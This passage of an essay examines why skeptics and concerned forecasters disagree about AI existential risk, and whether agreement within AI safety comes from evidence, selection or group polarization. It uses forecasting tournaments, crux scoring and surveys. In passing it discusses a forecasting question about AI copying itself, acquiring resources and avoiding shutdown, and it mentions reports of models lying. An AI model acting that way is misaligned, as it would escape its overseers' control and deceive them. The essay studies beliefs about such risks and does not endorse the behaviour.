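In odds, the concerned median was about 330 times the skeptical one at the start and about 210 times at the end. Even this narrowing was not all due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the same reason, which was that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited something like a new argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (One more raised a figure only to correct a typing error.)

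The project had no control group that followed the news without debating, so nobody can say exactly how much the debate contributed. The organizers also chose people who disagreed strongly and could defend their views well, and such people may be harder to persuade than most.

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the ones the other side wrote for itself. But one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's own list began with the claim that *survival* requires many things to go right, which was missing from the skeptics' version.

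Arguments often fail to change minds in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### How to score a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to find cruxes that people could check by 2030. They and the participants collected about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and what probability they would give to an existential catastrophe if it were.

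The *value of information* measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A question scores highly if the answer is uncertain and would make a large difference. Let *p* be the person's current probability of catastrophe, *c* the probability that the answer is yes, and *p₁* and *p₀* the probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the score is

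value of information = H(*p*) − [*c* × H(*p₁*) + (1 − *c*) × H(*p₀*)]

where H(*x*) = −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*). H is a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when a person is sure either way and greatest at 50%, so the formula gives the amount of uncertainty that the answer should remove on average.

In one example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If that happens, she will raise her risk estimate to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty about catastrophe, even though the question sounds important. It would still have ranked among the concerned group's better cruxes.

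A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, shows whether learning the answer to a question would bring two people's estimates closer together. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They then disagree only about how likely that growth is, and their dispute would be resolved by 2030.

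Nobody in the project found a crux like that. The best crux they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

The groups' median answers help explain why the effect is so small. The skeptics gave this finding a 1% chance, and it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase but less than one percentage point. The concerned group gave the finding a 25% chance, and their estimate of catastrophe would be 25% with it and about 23% without it.

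Someone who starts with a very low estimate of AI risk can't consistently expect to raise it much, because their current estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. A person who sees a 20% chance of raising their estimate to 1% must already be at 0.2% or higher. A skeptic at 0.1% must therefore consider a large increase improbable.

Progress in AI's abilities scored poorly as a crux. On one question, whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median skeptic gave a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. AI systems have since solved famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, for which OpenAI published a computer-checked solution in September 2026, as Live Science reported. But the skeptics had said that a yes would leave their estimate of AI risk at 0.12% rather than 0.10%, and the concerned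 group had said it would leave theirs at 20% rather than about 24%. By their own estimates, then, such results should do little to settle their disagreement.

### Agreement about AI and disagreement about time

The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by these figures gives a chance of catastrophe, given such AI, of roughly 0.1% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned participants. Nearly all of the gap in their risk estimates therefore comes from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe would be if such AI were developed.

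Part of the disagreement reflects different expectations about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

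Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely a wider set of bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, including extinction, a 50% fall in the population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median probability that at least one would happen was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years.

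This agreement is real but fairly loose, since one person could be thinking mainly of extinction and another of widespread misery. It shows that the skeptics were not dismissing the subject. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The dispute was also not only about whether a few people would survive in remote places. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the two groups still gave medians of 32% and 1%.

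### Waiting for one's peers

Some of the most informative cruxes were about whether forecasters or researchers would change their minds. For the skeptics, the question with the highest value of information was whether superforecasters as a group would become more worried by 2030. The median skeptic would put the risk at 1% if they did and 0.02% if they did not. For the concerned group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether highly respected alignment researchers would change their minds. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 6% if they did and 32% if they did not.

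Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may defer to their social group, or may reason that if colleagues whose judgment they trust change their minds, important new evidence must have appeared. The researchers consider the second explanation more likely. Relying on colleagues in this way is sensible as long as those colleagues are responding to evidence themselves. If each member of a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group can keep the same view for a long time, much as in an information cascade. Each side also named its own peers, so a change of mind among one side's peers might persuade that side but not the other.

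### Priors, long arguments and motives

Aumann's theorem seems to rule out this kind of open disagreement, so at least one of its conditions must have failed. An obvious possibility is that the two groups had different priors. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fate of other species, many of which died out after the arrival of humans, who were more intelligent. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. A general outlook would explain that pattern, but arguments specific to AI would not.

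Priors can't be the whole explanation, though. Even from a prior as low as 0.1%, the skeptics' median would have risen to about 1% if they had accepted that the case for concern had a likelihood ratio of 10. It rose to 0.12%, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.2. They may have already taken account of some of the arguments in 2022, but it seems more likely that, after 80 hours of work, they understood the arguments and considered them weak evidence.

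The skeptics explained their position by saying that they distrusted long theoretical arguments. They said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that stories about how this could happen were a poor basis for a forecast. Real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would have persuaded them more. Members of the concerned group were more willing to rely on arguments with several steps, and one of them countered that survival also requires many things to go right. The two framings can lead to very different probabilities. If a disaster requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%, but if safety requires five independent successes with the same odds, the probability of disaster is about 97%.

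Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about what this difference meant. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on this one, which might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, so the position may require long arguments. A third answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. The third commenter has a point, but assumes that people who forecast well a year or two ahead also forecast well for the rest of the century, and the tournament has so far produced no evidence that they do.

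Karger and colleagues find it puzzling that careful Bayesians would argue for so long without converging. They favor the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In the tournament, people who believed strongly in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

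Both findings fit motivated reasoning, and both have other explanations. Someone who thinks the danger comes from machines that don't exist yet should make unusual long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones. People who overestimate others' worry may spend most of their time with worried colleagues, which would point to enclave polarization or selection. There is also no reason to suspect only one side of motivated reasoning. One commenter argued that AI safety researchers gain a sense of historic importance from their beliefs, while superforecasters would lose little by moving to 2% or 3%. A tournament participant suspected that experts were inclined to overrate the risk and superforecasters to underrate it. The organizers of the 2023 project had recruited its skeptics because they had already defended low estimates in writing.

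The best supported of these readings seems to be that the two sides trusted theoretical arguments to different degrees, because the skeptics said in advance which kinds of evidence would and would not change their minds. Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact as new systems have appeared. Motives could still have influenced which standards of evidence each side found natural.

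### Causal disagreements in podcast interviews

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) locate the dispute in a similar place. *Why They Disagree* analyzes what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and early 2026. Two language models broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The premises could be current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

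Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different speakers. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. For each contradiction, they used the models to look for *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The table compares how often each type of premise was a root of disagreement with how common it was in the arguments.

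| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Guests disagreed mostly about cause and effect, and seldom about the present state of AI or whether extinction would be bad. Yann LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that good systems will help to contain bad ones, as spam filters contain spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, compared permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine and replied that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. More generally, optimists regarded AI as something its makers design, without the drives that evolution gave to animals, while pessimists thought its abilities and goals emerge in ways its makers can't foresee.

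The speakers in most pairs never debated each other, so a guest might have conceded a point that the models recorded as a disagreement. Speakers often leave their values unstated. The models tried to fill in missing premises, but they may have missed some conflicts of value. Koçak and colleagues analyze only the reasons people give in public and make no claim about why people hold their views. Someone could adopt a causal belief because it supports a conclusion they already like.

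Still, causal beliefs strongly affect rational convergence because they determine likelihood ratios. Mitchell and more worried researchers, for example, give different weight to the same reports of models lying because they disagree about the cause. Sharing more reports won't help much until they find an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

### What this implies for agreement within one group

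Shared arguments alone do not produce agreement. After eight weeks of reading, calls and debate, the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of about 200 in odds. The skeptics had read some of the same essays and papers as AI safety researchers, so shared reading is not enough to explain why the researchers agree. If their views are alike because they updated on that material, they must also have had similar priors and similar ideas about how much a theoretical argument should count. They could have had these before they joined the field, which would be selection, or picked them up from colleagues.

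Members of the concerned group worked in or near the same field and presumably knew much of the same literature, yet their estimates at the end of the project ranged from 2.4% to 55%, a factor of about 50 in odds. The group had been filtered for concern, and the organizers had expected every member to start above 10%, but the filtering had not made their views closely alike either.

Convergence that takes years remains possible, since an eight-week debate could not have detected it. Bengio read an argument in 2019, but it took several years and the arrival of ChatGPT for it to change his mind. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarize an opponent's case, and that it may take longer to acquire. People who spend years testing AI systems also see things that are hard to convey on a forum.

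## Tests that separate convergence from selection and group polarization

Opponents in the debates exchanged arguments for months without coming to agree, but that doesn't explain why people on the same side agree with each other. Rational convergence, selection and group polarization are three possible explanations, and they predict different results. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know who entered and left the field, what its members believed before and after they talked, and how well their forecasts matched later events.

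| What to measure | Rational convergence | Selection | Enclave polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Members change their minds | The average changes because people join and leave | Members change their minds |
| Discussion | Estimates move only as far as new evidence justifies | Estimates stay put | Estimates move the way the group leans, even without new evidence |
| Predictability | Changes average out to zero | There are no changes to predict | An observer who knows the group's leaning can predict the changes |
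| Accuracy | Members forecast better than outsiders | Members have no particular advantage | Forecasts err in the direction the group leans |

### Turnover

Suppose a field has 80 members, and their mean estimate of the risk from AI is 10%. Over five years, 20 members with a mean of 4% leave. The other 60 stay, and their mean rises from 12% to 15%. Meanwhile, 40 people join with a mean of 27.5%. The field now has 100 members and a mean of 20%.

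| Step | Mean afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (20 × 4% + 60 × 12%) / 80 | 10% | |
| 20 members leave | 12% | +2 |
| 60 members update | 15% | +3 |
| 40 people join: (60 × 15% + 40 × 27.5%) / 100 | 20% | +5 |

Turnover accounts for 7 of the 10 points, though someone who saw only the first and last surveys might think that the typical member had become twice as worried. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If the newcomers arrive before the others update, arrivals add 6.2 points and updating adds only 1.8. Either way, the calculation separates selection from the other two explanations, but it can't show whether the 60 who stayed were responding to good evidence or to office talk.

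The closest real data come from effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with AI safety. *Have EA priorities changed over time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) matched 184 people who had answered the movement's surveys in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 (about 20%) had raised AI to a top or near-top priority, and 7 (about 4%) had dropped it from that level. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that 42% of members had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 54% had moved toward protecting the long-term future and reducing existential risk.

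These figures show that many people changed their minds after joining. But they leave out anyone who quit, and if people who were unconvinced about AI risk tended to leave, the matched sample would make the movement toward AI look more one-sided than it was. Someone could also make AI a higher priority because they had found useful work to do on it, without thinking disaster any more likely.

Hurford and Barnett also show why comparing newcomers with veterans is a poor substitute for following the same people over time. Veterans cared less about global poverty than newcomers did in 2017 but more in 2015, so the 2017 gap is weak evidence that members lose interest in poverty the longer they stay. People who joined in different years may have had different views from the start.

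The same uncertainty affects later results about AI. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that the priority given to AI risk has risen steadily, and that engagement with the movement is by far the strongest predictor of members' priorities. Highly engaged people may have learned more, absorbed more of their friends' opinions, or stayed because they already agreed.

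A proper turnover test for AI safety would need each person's estimate of AI risk when they applied for their first job in the field, every year after that, and when they left. No published record seems to contain all three.

### The same forecasters over three years

A few prominent forecasters have published their timelines more than once. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, charts how 13 people's views have changed, along with forecasts from the site Metaculus and from FutureSearch itself. The milestone is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

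Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu did not. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

Turnover can't explain these changes, and enclave polarization doesn't easily explain what happened in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland had just published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. A group talking itself into stronger views should have moved to even earlier dates, but FutureSearch (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland drifted toward its own more conservative forecast.

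They also published their reasons for moving back to earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) Their main evidence was METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. Both had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, and their new estimates are 4 months and 4.5 months.

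Other reasons relied less on measurement. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The two forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that AI would soon automate their work.

This looks much more like learning than polarization, but it produced little convergence. The gap between the two dates narrowed from a little over two years before the new evidence to about two years afterwards.

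The chart has other limits. FutureSearch selected people whose track records it admires, and those people define the milestone differently. They also read each other's work, so some may have changed their dates by imitating others. Most importantly, the chart shows when they expect the milestone, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. A similar record of each person's probability of catastrophe, with reasons for every change, would be more useful here.

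### Before and after a discussion

Suppose three researchers each start at 50% on a claim, see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, and move to 75%. If their evidence is independent, pooling it gives odds of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, and all three should move to 96%. If they all read the same report, pooling adds nothing and they should stay at 75%. If two read the same report and the third has independent evidence, the odds are 9 to 1 and all three should move to 90%.

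As in the earlier examples of four researchers, an observer can't tell from the size of the shift alone whether the group reasoned well. The observer would also need to know what each person believed at the start and what evidence they brought.

| Shared prior | Likelihood ratio behind each 75% | If all have the same evidence | If each has independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 75% | 99.95% |
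| 50% | 3 | 75% | 96% |
| 90% | 1/3 | 75% | 25% |

In the last row, three people who all think the claim is probably true should conclude after talking that it is probably false, because each has learned a separate reason to doubt it. Enclave polarization would raise their confidence in the claim in every row.

An experimenter can avoid most of this difficulty by giving everyone the same evidence beforehand. If the group still moves consistently in the direction it already leaned, polarization is the likely explanation. Small shifts could be reasonable even then, because one person may notice a flaw in the evidence that the others missed. A recording of the discussion would show whether anyone heard a new point.

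Nobody seems to have run this experiment with AI safety researchers. The Colorado study of like-minded groups concerned political questions, and the 2022 and 2023 debates brought opponents together. The organizers of the 2026 summit came close by polling attendees before the event. If they had asked the same questions on the last day, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* could have reported whether the discussions changed anyone's answers.

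The nearest thing to such a test is a small study of a public event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then put common counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after, 89 people gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. (The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.)

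| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who already know an argument should learn little from hearing it again, so if the audience was responding to information, we would expect more familiar people to change their estimates less, as they did. But rational convergence also predicts that newcomers will end up close to the people who already knew the arguments, and they did not. Before the event, estimates had no clear relationship to familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, less familiar people gave higher estimates than more familiar ones.

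The newcomers may have heard a strong case without all the replies that experienced people know. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Selection also played a part, since these people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already around 50% before it began. A second survey a few months later and a comparison group that heard a skeptic would help show how much of the change came from learning.

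### Whether anyone could have predicted the change

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains that, contrary to what people sometimes say, a rational person can foresee the direction in which their beliefs will probably move, but the average change they expect has to be zero. If you are 99% sure who won an election, you should expect tomorrow's newspaper to make you surer. But the 99% chance that your confidence rises by one point is balanced by a 1% chance that it falls by 99 points.

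In Carlsmith's main example, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should therefore be 42%. They will probably become more worried, but the possible changes still cancel out:

0.8 × (+8 points) + 0.2 × (−32 points) = 0

For the same reason, the skeptics in the 2023 debate could not consistently expect a large rise in their estimates. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will become *x* times as large.

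Some people with low estimates should even expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace. You are drifting down a river, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. Only one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign a mile downstream. You will probably see no sign, and your estimated chance of dying will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position. Their worry should grow a little as AGI gets closer, so a steady rise does not by itself show that someone has reasoned badly.

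Carlsmith thinks he made a mistake himself. In 2021, he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems arrived. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened when he faced them than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He had accepted the argument intellectually, but it had not felt real. He advises people to take foreseeable alarm into account now, unless they have reason to think their future selves will be the biased ones, like someone with a fear of flying who panics once the plane takes off.

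To apply this to a whole field, researchers could ask newcomers for their current estimate and for the average of the estimates they might hold in a year. If people who enter the field with an estimate of 5% are usually at 25% a year later, whether the year's news about AI was alarming or reassuring, then something other than new evidence is probably changing their estimates. It could be pressure from colleagues, or a failure to account for arguments they knew they would hear.

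The test would need newcomers from many different years. Everyone who joined in 2022 saw the release of ChatGPT, so 200 people who became more worried that winter are closer to one observation than to 200. Similarly, financial markets' interest-rate forecasts can look predictably wrong in hindsight, and a commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that rational people produce this pattern when they are learning about something that changes slowly.

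Forecasters sometimes notice the problem in themselves. At the end of the post accompanying FutureSearch's chart, the writer admits to feeling that they know which way the next update will go. If they also expect their forecast to move that way on average, they should change it now.

### Too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that uses the size of people's changes of mind. It needs no judgment about what the evidence meant. *Movement* is the sum of the squares of all the changes in a person's probability *p*, and *uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero when the person is sure. For a rational person,

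expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

People who keep changing their minds should on average get closer to certainty. Suppose you toss two fair coins one after the other and want to know whether both will land heads. Your probability starts at 25%, so your uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16.

| Result | Your probability | Movement | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 | 1/4 |
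| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 | 1/4 |
| Tails first | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 | 1/2 |

The average movement is 3/16, exactly the uncertainty you started with. But if you toss heads and then tails, your movement is 5/16, well above the average, even though you made no mistake.

For this reason, one person's path proves almost nothing unless the movement is extreme. A rational person who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, which would take roughly nine swings between 25% and 75%. Very little movement is never suspicious, since a long series of small, reassuring observations can bring a rational person to certainty with hardly any. The test therefore can't establish whether Hinton or Bengio is biased.

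The test is much more powerful with many people and many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 political events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Random reporting errors exaggerate movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole excess. AI safety researchers whose forecasts moved 20% too much would therefore be no worse than ordinary forecasters.

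A later experiment suggests one reason for the excess. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI researchers do the same, they could be overreacting to each week's minor test results and could also have responded too slowly to the scaling laws.

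The movement test is poorly suited to detecting enclave polarization, because it detects a pull toward 50%, while enclave polarization pulls people toward one particular answer. Suppose newcomers to a field regularly go from 5% to 25%. Their movement is only 0.04, but their uncertainty has risen by 0.14, so the test shows an excess of 0.18. If the field's veterans regularly go from 75% to 90%, the test shows too little movement, by 0.075. The same social pressure produces opposite results, which could cancel out in a mixed group. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at catching a drift toward one answer. Averaging the changes in belief would work better here.

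Timelines are even harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be very likely for some rational person. The test works only if forecasters also report how uncertain they are. The expected squared change in their expected date must then equal the expected fall in the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose forecasters expect AGI in 2035, with a standard deviation of six years. If they typically shift their expected dates by two years over the following year, their variance should fall on average from 36 to 32, which reduces the standard deviation to about 5.7 years.

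New evidence can sometimes make a forecast less certain. When a reader asked whether another year of data should make its forecasts more certain, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that they might become less certain if AGI began to look further off, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years. Most forecasters publish only a median and a rough range for their timelines, which is too little information for the test.

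Researchers need many probability estimates from the same safety researchers, on the same questions, over several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel could eventually provide such data for AI experts in general.

### Accuracy

If safety researchers expect AGI soon because they read the evidence well, they should also be good at predicting the next year's progress. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted what would happen in AI during 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

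People with short and long timelines predicted 2025 about equally well on five benchmarks related to AI research. Those who expected such intelligence by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had a mean of +0.059, where higher is better. This gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

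This counts somewhat against the idea that short timelines come from a superior understanding of AI progress, but predicting benchmark scores may be a poor test of that understanding. People with short timelines tended to predict higher scores. But Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real work. This is an important part of the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. The sample was also narrow. Most participants found the survey through a newsletter or social media posts about AI, and 90% of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so few people with very long timelines took part.

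The direction of the errors is more informative about polarization, because a group whose discussions had led it to expect rapid progress should have overestimated that progress.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
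| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters overestimated results on only one of the five benchmarks, and AI companies earned almost twice as much as the forecasters expected. But they overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three, which is the kind of mistake people make when most of their acquaintances share their worries. So their beliefs about other people show some sign of a like-minded group's influence, but their beliefs about AI don't.

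One year is a short record, but the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to take part in a second round, which will add more results. Neither round can directly test beliefs about catastrophe, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk.

### When more than one explanation is true

Shalizi and Thomas begin their paper with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might say yes because Joey's example would inspire him, which is influence. The two might have become friends because they both love jumping off bridges, which is selection. Or they might both be standing on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying, which corresponds to shared evidence. All three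 could apply at once, if two thrill-seekers went out on a collapsing bridge and one hesitated until the other jumped.

Beliefs about AI risk can have mixed causes of this kind. Suppose 1,000 students who put the risk at 5% all hear the same case for concern. Forty find it persuasive, raise their estimates to 27.5%, and take jobs in AI safety. The other 960 find it slightly weaker than they expected and drop to about 4%. The 40 could be the newcomers in the turnover example, where arrivals added 5 points to the field's mean. The calculation counts all 5 points as selection, even though every newcomer reached their estimate by changing their mind in response to an argument.

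It would also be incomplete to say that evidence produced the field's agreement. The mean across all 1,000 students is still 5%, so a survey of all of them would find no overall movement toward concern. If the argument had instead moved all 1,000 to 27.5%, and only 40 had wanted the jobs, the field would look exactly the same. The two cases would differ only in the views of the people who heard the argument and did not join.

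The causes can also work in the other order, with similar people gathering first and updating afterwards. For example, people with a prior of 10% might be drawn to the same research group, while most of their colleagues elsewhere have a prior of 1%. If everyone then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the group moves to 25% and the others move to about 3%. Evidence explains why the group is more worried than it used to be, but selection explains why it is more worried than everyone else, because everyone saw the same evidence and updated correctly. Such a group would also do badly on Miller's condition of social diversity, even though none of its members had made a mistake.

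Shalizi and Thomas show that when similar people are friends and also influence each other, a trait can predict a behavior that it does nothing to cause. If worry about AI happened to start among a few philosophers and spread through their friends, a survey might find that philosophers were unusually worried. Friendship would explain the pattern, but someone reading the survey could wrongly conclude that philosophical training helps people understand the argument.

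According to Shalizi and Thomas, researchers can separate influence from selection if they measure the hidden traits that affect either people's choice of friends or their behavior. For AI risk, this would mean recording people's priors and how much they trust theoretical arguments before they have contact with the field.

A simpler test would be a lottery. AI safety fellowship programs could choose at random among equally qualified applicants and, a year later, survey both those they admitted and those they rejected. Since only chance would separate the two groups, any consistent difference between them would come from the program. The organizers would still have to find out whether the fellows had learned something or had only absorbed the views around them, and the lottery would not explain why all the applicants were worried enough to apply.
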